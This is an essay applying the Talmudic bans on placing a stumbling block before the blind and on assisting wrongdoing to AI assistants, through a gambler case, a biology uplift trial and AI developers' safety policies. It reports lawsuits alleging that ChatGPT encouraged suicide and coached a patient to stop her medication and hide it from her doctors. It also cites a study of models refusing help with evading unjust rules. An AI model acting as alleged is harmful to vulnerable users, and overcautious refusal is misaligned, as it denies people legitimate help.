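Suppose a man tells an assistant on Monday that he has lost £6,000 on football since January and is giving up gambling. He asks for help writing to his bank to block payments to betting companies. On Saturday morning he asks which teams to back that afternoon. The assistant's memory of past conversations includes Monday's.

Betting is legal where he lives, and traditions disagree about whether it is wrong. If he is single and spends only his own money, he is not clearly harming anyone else. The case for holding back depends on what he said on Monday.

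The gambler resembles the nazirite and fits Maimonides' description well. He hasn't forgotten the £6,000. But a nazirite's vow has legal force and he can't cancel it just by wanting a drink, while the gambler made a resolution, which people are free to abandon. If the assistant holds him to what he said on Monday, it sides with one of his decisions against another, and he could fairly ask why the earlier one should take precedence.

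There is some reason to prefer what he said on Monday, when he was thinking about his life as a whole and took a practical step to make betting harder. On Saturday, a match is only a few hours away. A good response would mention what he said, leave out the tips and offer to help him get through the afternoon. It needn't lecture him or pretend to know nothing about football. If he writes back that he has changed his mind, that alone shouldn't settle the matter, because a man giving in to the habit would say the same thing. If he explains three weeks later, with no match coming up, that he has decided to put £5 a month into an office sweepstake, the assistant has much less reason to refuse.

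His request also falls under the first half of *lifnei iver* because he is asking for advice. Tips that encourage him to bet don't suit a man who has lost £6,000 and wants to stop. Someone who rejected the idea of blindness through desire would still have to consider that.

Small changes to the story matter. If he had told the assistant on Monday to refuse him betting tips however he later asked, refusing would carry out his instructions, and Mill could hardly object. If he had never mentioned giving up, he would be an ordinary customer asking about football, and the assistant shouldn't infer an addiction from an interest in odds. If he had turned the memory off, the assistant couldn't know about his resolution, and neither the developer nor the deployer would be at fault for an ordinary answer. If the deployer were a betting company that told its assistant to win back customers who were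 trying to quit, it would be exploiting the weakness Maimonides described.

### Self-harm

All these standards have limits when a person is thinking about suicide. He may not intend to harm anyone else, and he may have no commitment that forbids suicide. Most traditions oppose it, but several countries now let doctors help some seriously ill patients to die, and many religious and secular people approve.

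Jewish law forbids suicide, and anyone who helps someone commit it breaks *lifnei iver* at least. On the shared-wrong theory, the helper has also taken part in a killing. An ancient rabbinic commentary derives the ban on suicide from Genesis 9:5, "for your lifeblood I will require a reckoning". God says this to Noah and his sons, before the Torah was given to Israel, so there is a good argument that the ban applies to everyone.

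Non-Orthodox Jews often regard suicide as more like a death from illness than a sin. On that view, the person's blindness is closer to being unable to see than to looking away. In 1998 a journal of Conservative Judaism published a ruling on assisted suicide by the movement's law committee. It holds that people have a duty to find out why someone is asking for help to die and to improve those circumstances. If the reason is severe pain, it recommends better pain treatment. Mill's exception for people too agitated to think supports a similar response, so the charge of paternalism is weakest when someone is in a crisis. Either this Jewish reasoning or Mill's exception can justify an assistant that withholds help with suicide and directs the person to human support.

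OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it had then, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, and some may have received useful help. But a developer can't regard such users as a remote possibility.

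### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's "suicide coach" and isolated him from the people close to him.

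More suits followed, and California's courts grouped many of them into one proceeding in San Francisco. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, the suits all claim that GPT-4o was a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discussed eight of the suits. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

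Three suits filed in October 2026 include claims of negligence, wrongful death and "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide", according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. This law covers both halves of *lifnei iver*, advice and help, but the word "deliberately" makes a claim hard to prove against a company whose staff never saw the conversation.

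One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over three months it led him towards darker philosophy and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted them. If the allegations are true, he didn't come to the chatbot with a settled wish for it to serve. The complaint about the philosophy is closer to the Sifra's case of bad advice than to the case of giving wine to a nazirite. The complaint that nobody alerted his parents recalls the separate commandment not to stand by when a neighbour's life is in danger.

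OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It said in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also attributed the harm to his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

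The argument from misuse would carry little weight under *lifnei iver*, since the second half of the law exists for cases where the other person chooses the wrong. Adam's history of suicidal thoughts may bear on what caused his death, but it also made him the sort of person the ban protects. The 100 referrals are better evidence for the company, because they suggest that it tried to make the model steer people towards help, but they don't settle the matter. A host who tells a nazirite a hundred times not to drink and then hands him wine has still helped him drink. The parents say that ChatGPT did something like that, OpenAI says that it didn't cause the death, and a court will have to read the conversations. On foreseeability, OpenAI published its estimate after Adam died, so the estimate can't show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

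In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December the coordinated group had 33 (Focal News 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Eight state attorneys general also sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*) compare their suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta. When KQED covered the Habib case on 1 December, it was still unclear whether the law can hold a developer responsible for such a death (*Families Suing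 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

Another suit concerns a user who doesn't seem to have wanted to die. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, wanted to stop taking her seizure medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan to stop and encouraged her to keep it from her doctors. She died in February 2026, a day before OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

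IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports the family's unusual legal argument that advice on prescription medicine deserved the same hard limit as reproducing copyrighted text. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let users override the copyright rule, but it gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority.

The comparison is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a complete ban on such advice would also affect people who only want to know whether two medicines are safe together. The company says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Maimonides' rule that advice must suit the person suggests a narrower limit. Wan had a right to dislike her medicine and to ask about life without it. If the allegations are true, she knew what she was choosing but not what it would do to her, and her doctors were the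 people most likely to tell her.

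## Help the wrongdoer could not do without

The biblical ban applies only when the wrongdoer could not have managed without the helper. The Talmud concludes that pouring wine for a nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it, does not break the biblical ban if he already has wine at home. This limit matters to AI companies because much of what an assistant can explain is also available from books, websites or another company's assistant.

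### An idolater with an animal of his own

The rule comes from a discussion of trade with idolaters (Avodah Zarah 6a–6b). A mishnah forbids Jews to do business with them in the three days before a pagan festival, and the rabbis of the *Babylonian Talmud* consider two possible reasons. The first is that an idolater who profits from a deal will thank his god for it. The second is *lifnei iver*, because someone who buys an animal just before a festival may sacrifice it, and the Noahide laws forbid idolatry.

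To tell the two reasons apart, the rabbis consider an idolater who already owns an animal. He still profits from the deal, so he may give thanks. But he could have made his sacrifice without buying anything, so the seller hasn't put a stumbling block in front of him.

Rabbi Natan's rule about the nazirite then comes up as an objection. He forbade people to hold out a cup of wine to a nazirite, who could presumably have picked it up himself. That suggests the ban covers even help the wrongdoer doesn't need, in which case it shouldn't matter whether the idolater has an animal of his own.

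Rabbi Natan meant a case where two people are on opposite sides of a river. The wine is on one bank and the nazirite is on the other, so he can't get it unless somebody passes it across. Rabbi Natan said "hold out" where he could have said "hand", which suggests someone reaching over a gap.

Halakhists still use the image of a river to separate two kinds of case. In a case of "two sides of the river", the wrongdoer can't reach the forbidden thing without the helper, so the helper breaks the biblical ban. In a case of "one side", the wrongdoer can reach it himself, so the biblical ban doesn't apply, though a lesser rabbinic one may.

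The verb "hold out" is weak proof, since people also hold out cups to guests at the same table. The verb is old, because the Tosefta's version of the rule, which Gray prints, also uses it. But the river is a Babylonian addition, apparently made to reconcile two rulings that would otherwise conflict.

The test is whether the wrongdoer can reach the forbidden item without help, even when he owns it. Ohr Somayach's *Avoda Zara 2-8*, a study guide from a Jerusalem yeshiva, explains that nobody may pass a nazirite his own wine if he can't get to it himself.

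### How much effort counts as a river

Most things are easier to get than wine across a river but harder to get than a jar in the cupboard. Medieval and later authorities disagree about these cases.

Rashi explains the rule only in terms of whether the wrongdoer could commit the sin without help. He doesn't say how much effort that may take, and later writers take him to mean that a person who could get the wine only with great trouble still counts as able to get it himself. Menachem Meiri, a Provençal commentator born in the thirteenth century, disagreed. He wrote that if someone can't find the thing "without great effort", others may not make it easy for him to get.

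The *Ketav Sofer*, a nineteenth-century Hungarian authority known by the title of his book, went further and held that the wrongdoer and the thing are on the same side of the river only if it is close at hand. If the wrongdoer would have to go to the market and buy it, then "perhaps" the ban applies to anyone who saves him the trip. Yeshivat Har Etzion's lecture objects that the Talmud's phrase clearly implies otherwise, and a river is indeed a much bigger obstacle than a trip to the market.

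*Halachic Stumbling Blocks*, an article on the website Din Online, also cites a ruling by Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority whose glosses guide most Ashkenazi Jews. He held that a wrongdoer who can buy what he needs elsewhere is "on one side of the river", meaning he could get it without the helper. The *Emunat Shmuel*, a later collection of rulings, disagrees because the wrongdoer still depends on someone to sell it to him.

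The table shows whether, under three of these views, a neighbour breaks the biblical ban by giving a cup of wine to a nazirite who asks for it.

| Where else the nazirite could get wine | Rashi | Meiri | *Ketav Sofer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own cupboard | No | No | No |
| A shop down the road | No | No | Perhaps |
| A town three days' walk away | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nowhere he can reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

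Rashi's view is easier to apply and closer to the Talmud's image. Meiri's fits better with Maimonides' idea that desire blinds a sinner, because an obstacle gives the person time to see again. The gambler who asked his bank to block payments to betting companies could still have walked to a betting shop, but he wanted the block because the walk might be enough to stop him on a Saturday afternoon.

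### When he would do it anyway, but less

Another problem is that an idolater who already has an animal can make two sacrifices if he buys a second, so the seller seems responsible for the extra one. One answer is that he meant to make only one sacrifice, so the purchase just changes which animal he uses.

Yom Tov Asevilli, a Spanish authority known as the Ritva, gives a different answer. He holds that if someone could have done wrong without our help, *lifnei iver* doesn't apply, even if our help lets him do more of it. He reasons similarly about shepherds. The Talmud suspects them of theft because they let their flocks graze in other people's fields, and it forbids people to entrust sheep to them. The Ritva asks why, since a shepherd with his own flock will trespass anyway. He suggests that the owner breaks only the lesser ban on assisting, or else that the Talmud means a shepherd with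 no sheep. Both answers assume that adding sheep to a flock that is going to trespass doesn't break *lifnei iver*.

Elsewhere, the Ritva required a close causal link between the help and the wrong. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Lifnei Iver (I)*, he cleared the agent who arranges a priest's betrothal to a divorced woman, because the priest sins only when he sleeps with her, and the agent has no part in that.

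It isn't clear whether his leniency covered help that was certain to increase wrongdoing. He wrote that the idolater "may" increase his wrongdoing, and Yeshivat Har Etzion's third lecture infers that he might have forbidden help that was certain to. His teacher, the Ra'ah, allowed even that. The Ritva also considered a stricter rule, under which nobody could hand wine to a nazirite who was certain to drink it, even if the nazirite had his own wine.

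This leniency matters more for AI than in the sheep case. A fraudster who writes 200 fake invoices a day by hand might use an assistant to send 20,000. He was already a fraudster, so on the Ritva's view whoever supplied the assistant hasn't broken the biblical ban. Someone who holds that a helper shares in the wrong can't accept this, as the lecture points out, because the helper has taken part in 19,800 more frauds a day.

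Even a follower of the Ritva could resist the conclusion by arguing that the fraudster could not have reached those 19,800 people by hand, so with respect to them he was on the far side of the river, needing help. The Ritva doesn't seem to have considered help that multiplies a wrong a hundredfold, and cases of one more ox or a few more sheep are a poor guide to it.

### Information that is already online

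Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. A developer who defends an answer by saying that the information is already online is claiming that the answer gives no uplift. In the Talmud's terms, the claim is that the user was on the same side of the river as the wine and could have reached it without help.

A wrongdoer can get the answers to some questions without an AI assistant. If someone asks how to open a cheap padlock without the key, and a search engine would show him a video, Rashi and Meiri would both hold that he could do without the assistant's help. The *Ketav Sofer* might agree, since typing a question into a search engine is no harder than typing it into a chatbot.

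The defence is weaker when the information is scattered through forty technical papers. Meiri would say that finding and combining it takes great effort, so an assistant that does this in a minute has made a hard thing easy. Even Rashi's view may not help the developer, because his test is whether this wrongdoer could find and use the information without help, not whether somebody could. A nazirite's wine may belong to him and still be out of reach, and public papers are similarly out of reach for a user who can't understand them, however long he spends.

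To know that, someone has to compare what people achieve with an assistant and without one.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy.

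The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet-only group is therefore a fair test of how far novices get with what is "already online".

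Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, though that gap could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

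So few people finished the harder tasks that Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that someone with a model was 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as someone with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that 142 would succeed with a model, and the interval runs from 74 to 262. So the models might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

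The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. They also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, which a real wrongdoer would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. However, the researchers registered the design in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

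Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good guide to the worst that advanced models could do, and the models have changed since. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. In biology and chemistry, the first danger threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The people in the trial had much the same background. Anthropic promises to keep filters and other protections in place against such help.

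Neither document measures what a novice can do at a laboratory bench, so they can't replace the trial. But they are a reason not to assume that a result from mid-2025 describes current models.

### How Rashi and Meiri would read the results

Rashi's test is whether anyone needed the assistant to succeed. Five people completed the core sequence with only the internet, so at least some novices could do it without AI. The AI group did no better, so the trial provides no evidence that anyone needed the models to succeed. A developer who relied on Rashi in mid-2025 could have cited this result with some justification, though such a small trial could easily have missed an effect.

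The pooled estimate is harder to reconcile with Rashi's leniency, which covers help that only saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway. If a model raises the number of successes from 100 to 142, at least 42 people succeed who would otherwise have failed. They needed the help, so the leniency doesn't cover them, and the developer can't tell which users they are.

Because the trial ended after eight weeks, it can't show which of the 42 needed the model and which only needed longer. Some of them might have succeeded alone in the tenth week, in which case the model only saved them time. Rashi would class them with the person on the same side of the river as the forbidden item, who could reach it without help.

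Meiri would look at effort, where the evidence of a benefit is stronger. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far. But Meiri forbids making a hard thing *easy*, and the models didn't do that, since 73 of the 77 people who had them failed to complete the core sequence. So Meiri might not condemn the developer for these models either. The *Ketav Sofer* probably would, since none of this was close at hand for a novice and the models brought it somewhat closer.

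If a more capable model enabled novices to do in a week what they could otherwise have done in a year of hard work, Meiri would forbid the help and Rashi would not.

### Helpers who can be replaced

The internet group in the trial had no AI, but outside a laboratory, a user whose assistant refuses him can try another company's. The Talmud's example of the river doesn't cover a person who can't get what he wants by himself but can get it from someone else.

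Later authorities argued about this in the case of loans at interest, where the borrower enables the lender's sin as well as committing his own. The *Penei Moshe*, a seventeenth-century Ottoman collection of rulings, holds that the borrower breaks *lifnei iver* only if the lender couldn't have found another borrower. If plenty of other people want the money, the lender could commit the sin without him, as in the case where both people are on the same side of the river.

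The *Mishneh LaMelekh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code by Judah Rosanes of Constantinople, rejects this. In Rosanes's view, a Jew's help counts as unnecessary only if the wrongdoer could manage alone or with a non-Jew's help. If he needs a Jew, whichever Jew helps him breaks the ban, because every other Jew who could help is under the same prohibition.

Rosanes found support in the Tosafists. They had asked why a Jew who teaches Torah to a non-Jew, which the Talmud restricts, doesn't also break *lifnei iver*. They answered that the student could have learned from another non-Jew. Rosanes inferred that the availability of another *Jewish* teacher would have been no excuse. The Har Etzion lecture replies that the Tosafists may have mentioned only a non-Jewish teacher because a non-Jew would have had trouble finding a Jew willing to teach him. It adds that the Tosafists appear to side with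 the *Penei Moshe* elsewhere.

The reasoning behind the *Penei Moshe* is that a helper who steps aside changes nothing if someone else immediately takes his place. The reasoning behind the *Mishneh LaMelekh* is less obvious, and the lecture offers two possible explanations. One is that the law presumes Jews will obey it. Since nobody else is supposed to help, the person who does counts as indispensable. The other is that Jews are collectively responsible for preventing sin, so none can excuse himself by pointing to others who share the duty.

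These explanations lead to different results when everyone knows that somebody else will help. The lecture describes an Israeli officer whose duties on the Sabbath included bringing a telephone to secular soldiers. If he refused, his commander would bring it himself. If the *Mishneh LaMelekh* relies on a presumption that other Jews will refuse, the officer may bring the telephone, because the commander doesn't keep the Sabbath and won't refuse. If it relies on collective responsibility, the commander's willingness does not excuse the officer.

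Taragin, in *The Nature of Lifnei Iver*, suggests that the two sides disagree about what the ban is for. If it forbids creating a hazard, the borrower is innocent, because a lender surrounded by willing borrowers is already in danger. If it forbids contributing to a sin, the borrower is guilty, because he is one of the two parties to the transaction. This explains the loan well, but not why Rosanes would excuse a helper whom a non-Jew could replace, since that helper contributes just as much. The presumption and the idea of collective responsibility both account for the exception, because neither extends to non-Jews.

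Prominent authorities support each side. Din Online's article counts many in favour of the *Mishneh LaMelekh* and advises following its ruling, because the ban comes from the Torah. Under that ruling, a Jewish wholesaler in Israel can't justify selling forbidden food to a Jew by pointing out that other Jewish shops stock it.

### "A rival will do it anyway"

AI companies make the *Penei Moshe*'s argument about their competitors. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

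OpenAI had already allowed for the argument in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach, and the company applied it to Astra in August.

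These conditions make OpenAI's clause stricter than the *Penei Moshe*, under which a borrower only needs to know that the lender has other customers. OpenAI must wait until a rival has released something. It must also consider whether its own change would add to the total harm, which the Ritva wouldn't require. The clause fits quite well with the *Mishneh LaMelekh* if that view rests on a presumption, because OpenAI assumes that its rivals will behave responsibly until one visibly doesn't. If the *Mishneh LaMelekh* rests on collective responsibility, the clause has no basis, because one company's lapse doesn't release the others.

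Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Its earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. These mainly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

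If Anthropic is clearly ahead and nobody else will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. This is like the case of the two sides of the river, because the world can get the model only from Anthropic. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay until it does. This second situation resembles a town where all the shopkeepers keep the law.

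Neither promise covers a close race against companies with weak safeguards, which is when a borrower would invoke the *Penei Moshe*. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic kept the same commitments but added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. When it first clarified the point in April, Anthropic said that it had always been free to pause in such cases. Because that freedom doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, the change gives outsiders little more to rely on in a close race.

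Anthropic also makes an argument that the *Penei Moshe* doesn't. The borrower says only that his refusal would achieve nothing. Anthropic says its refusal could do harm, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This might be true, and someone who thinks the ban is about results should take it seriously. But it is a prediction by a company that profits if people believe it, and Anthropic itself says the situation has not yet arisen.

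The argument also applies much better to a company's decision to develop a model than to what the model does for a particular user. Anthropic can keep competing with other developers and still have Claude refuse to help someone make a weapon. The company says it will keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

### Whether rivals share the duty

Read literally, Rosanes's ruling in the *Mishneh LaMelekh* may excuse a Jewish AI developer whose rivals aren't Jewish, because the user could get the same help from a non-Jew. But Rosanes assumed that the ban didn't bind the other helper. If the *Peri Megadim* is right that non-Jews may not help with murder or theft, then a non-Jewish rival is under the same prohibition in the cases that matter most, and the excuse should fail. This is an inference, since none of the authorities quoted here combines the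 two rulings.

People outside halakha can ask whether rival companies share some other duty. On weapons they do, because nearly every moral tradition forbids helping a murderer. According to GovAI, the companies' own safety policies have also become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies bound by the same law are in much the same position as the Jews in Rosanes's argument, and can hardly cite each other's possible violations as permission. The argument is weaker where a rival's government imposes no such law, or where companies sincerely disagree about what is harmful.

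Without some shared duty, the *Penei Moshe*'s argument has a bad result when everyone uses it. If five companies can each supply something dangerous, each can say that the other four would supply it anyway, so all five are excused and the user gets it. Under the *Mishneh LaMelekh*, all five must refuse, which prevents the user from getting it from them if they all comply.

The same problem affects how companies measure uplift. If they compared each new model with their rivals' current ones, the uplift would always look small, even as all the models became more dangerous. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It considers what a well-resourced team could do without the new model, and suggests as a baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This leaves out rivals' newer models, much as Rosanes leaves out help available from other Jews.

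The case is different once a developer publishes a model that anyone can download and run at home. A user who can operate it no longer needs a company's cooperation, and even Rosanes might put him on one side of the river. That excuses companies that later offer the same help, but not the developer who published the model, because the user had no such means before then.

Gray notes that most Jews in Roman Palestine didn't accept the early rabbis' authority and would go on lending at interest whatever the rabbis said. She suggests that by extending the ban to witnesses, guarantors and scribes, the rabbis could at least keep their own followers from taking part. A lender could still find a scribe who didn't care about the ban, but he had to look for one. If the companies with the most capable AI models refuse a request, the user may likewise have to make do with a weaker model or do more of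 the work himself. By Meiri's standard, a company that offers him a more capable model has made a hard thing easy, even though he could have gone elsewhere.

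## Help the wrongdoer could have done without

A neighbour who pours wine for a nazirite who already has some at home does not break the biblical ban, but he may break a rabbinic one. The rabbinic ban, which halakhists call *mesayea* ("assisting"), covers help that the wrongdoer could have done without. Its scope depends on two comments by the Tosafists that seem to contradict each other.

### The apostate's food and the beggar's basket

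The Tosafists' comment on Avodah Zarah 6b concerns a Jew who has taken up idolatry and wants forbidden food that belongs to him. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind (2)*, they say nobody may hand it to him if he can't reach it himself, because he will certainly eat it. If he can reach it, anyone may pass it to him, although he is just as certain to eat it.

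The Tosafists' comment on Shabbat 3a concerns a beggar on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids carrying things from the street into a house. He stands outside and puts his basket into the hands of a householder inside. The Mishnah holds the beggar guilty and the householder innocent, and the Talmud adds that the householder has done nothing forbidden. The Tosafists agreed that he hadn't broken *lifnei iver*, because the beggar could have put the basket inside without him. But they thought that helping a Jewish beggar do this would still break the rabbinic rule that a Jew must "separate" another from sin. They concluded that the beggar in the Mishnah must be a non-Jew, whom the Sabbath laws don't bind.

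So the Tosafists permit dispensable help in one comment and forbid it in the other. Moses Isserles read these as conflicting opinions, which is quite possible, since the Tosafists were several generations of scholars. In his ruling on selling idolaters things for worship that they could buy elsewhere, he records a lenient view and a strict one, and adds that "common practice is to be lenient". Other authorities tried to reconcile the two comments by looking for a difference between the cases.

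### Attempts to reconcile them

The Shach thought the difference lay in who receives the help. A Jew may not assist another Jew to sin, but the ban on assisting doesn't cover help given to non-Jews or to Jews who have abandoned the law. According to a later lecture from Yeshivat Har Etzion, he also excluded help given to a Jew who routinely ignores only the rule in question. Oddly, this makes others freer to help a man do wrong when he is more settled in doing it.

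The Ritva allows giving someone a thing he could get anyway, even if the giver suspects how he will use it, unless he asks for it expressly in order to sin. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains this by contrasting the two bans. Someone breaks *lifnei iver* when another person sins because of him, whatever either of them said. *Mesayea* forbids helping a wrongdoer, and a person doesn't count as one until he has made his plan clear. This reasoning is weakest for the apostate. The Tosafists thought his intentions were certain, so it isn't obvious why stating them aloud should make a difference.

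The *Ketav Sofer* and Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, distinguish the two cases by when the help is given. Whoever hands the apostate his food helps him before he sins, while the householder takes the basket as the beggar is breaking the Sabbath. On this view, *mesayea* forbids taking part in a wrong as it is committed, so it doesn't cover help given beforehand.

The *Ketav Sofer* cites as proof the mishnah that lets a woman lend her sieve to a less observant neighbour but not work alongside her. Rashi comments that one may not actively help sinners "at the time of the sin". But the mishnah gives *darkhei shalom* (the "ways of peace", meaning good relations between people) as its reason for allowing the loan, so without that motive the loan might be forbidden too. The Netziv, the nineteenth-century head of the Volozhin yeshiva, rejected the proof for this reason but accepted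 the rule on other grounds. He used it to let a Jewish butcher sell non-kosher meat to customers who could buy it elsewhere, because they would sin only when they ate it.

Ettlinger cites a better text, a mishnah about a Jew who makes wine in a state of ritual impurity. Others may not press the grapes with him but may help him bring the barrels, and the mishnah does not mention the ways of peace. Gray shows that the Babylonian phrase behind the word *mesayea* comes from a similar ruling against treading grapes with such a man. The phrase therefore began as part of a rule about working side by side, which fits the *Ketav Sofer*'s view.

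One of the Ritva's answers about the shepherds counts against him, because it treats the owner of the sheep as "assisting" even though the trespass comes much later. That answer also fits poorly with the Ritva's own rule about stated purposes, since shepherds don't announce that they intend to trespass. The Vilna Gaon, the leading Lithuanian authority of the eighteenth century, applied *mesayea* to earlier help as well. Yechiel Yaakov Weinberg, a twentieth-century authority, allowed earlier help only where the other person might not be planning to sin at all.

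### Where the duty comes from

YUTorah's *Helping to Sin* (2005) lists several possible sources for the ban. It may be a rabbinic extension of *lifnei iver*, or it may come from *arvut*, the principle that Jews answer for one another's conduct, or from the duty in Leviticus 19:17 to rebuke a fellow who does wrong. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, most authorities treat the ban as a prohibition in its own right.

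The choice affects who the ban protects. *Lifnei iver* covers everyone, whereas *arvut* binds Jews to other Jews, which would explain why the Shach left non-Jews out. Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century Jerusalem authority, let a Jewish nurse hand a doctor forms that he would fill in on the Sabbath without medical need, partly because one earlier authority had held that *arvut* binds only men. Akiva Eiger, an early nineteenth-century authority, had held that it binds women too.

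If the ban rests on mutual responsibility (*arvut*), it hardly applies to a non-Jewish developer with non-Jewish users. That may settle the legal question. But the idea that a person shouldn't help someone who has announced a plan to do wrong doesn't depend on *arvut*, and the Ritva's and the *Ketav Sofer*'s tests can be applied to an AI assistant whatever its users believe.

### When the user says what it is for

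Online videos show how to open a cheap padlock without the key, so the Ritva would let an assistant explain it. If the user adds that the lock is on his neighbour's shed and that he wants the bicycle inside, then by the Ritva's test the assistant should refuse, even though the uplift is still close to zero because the videos are available. A developer who judged answers by uplift alone would treat the two requests the same.

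The Ritva's rule is meant to keep the helper from knowingly joining in. Preventing the theft can't be its main purpose, because the rule already assumes that the thief can manage alone. The test can therefore still serve the rule's purpose if thieves learn not to mention the bicycle, though it would then stop very few thefts and treat a candid user worse than a sly one. Yekutiel Yehuda Halberstam, the Hasidic leader known as the Klausenberger Rebbe, limited *mesayea* to cases where the sin is certain to follow. A stated purpose is usually the closest an assistant gets to that certainty.

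A harder problem is that a user who says he wants to break a rule may not be describing a wrong. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of language models on requests for help evading rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. In 57.5% of cases, the models' responses addressed the reason the rule was undermined but still declined to help. Such a model would refuse a woman who says she wants to get around her husband's ban on her having a bank account. The Ritva's test concerns a stated wrong, so someone must first decide whether the rule deserves obedience.

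### From explaining to doing

The *Ketav Sofer*'s test separates an assistant that explains from one that acts. If a consultant wants to bill a client for 40 hours he didn't work, an assistant that tells him how to lay out an invoice helps him before the fraud, while one that sends the invoice from his email account takes part in the fraud as it happens. An AI agent (an assistant that carries out tasks with software tools) does far more than the householder in the Talmud, who raised the question just by holding out his hands.

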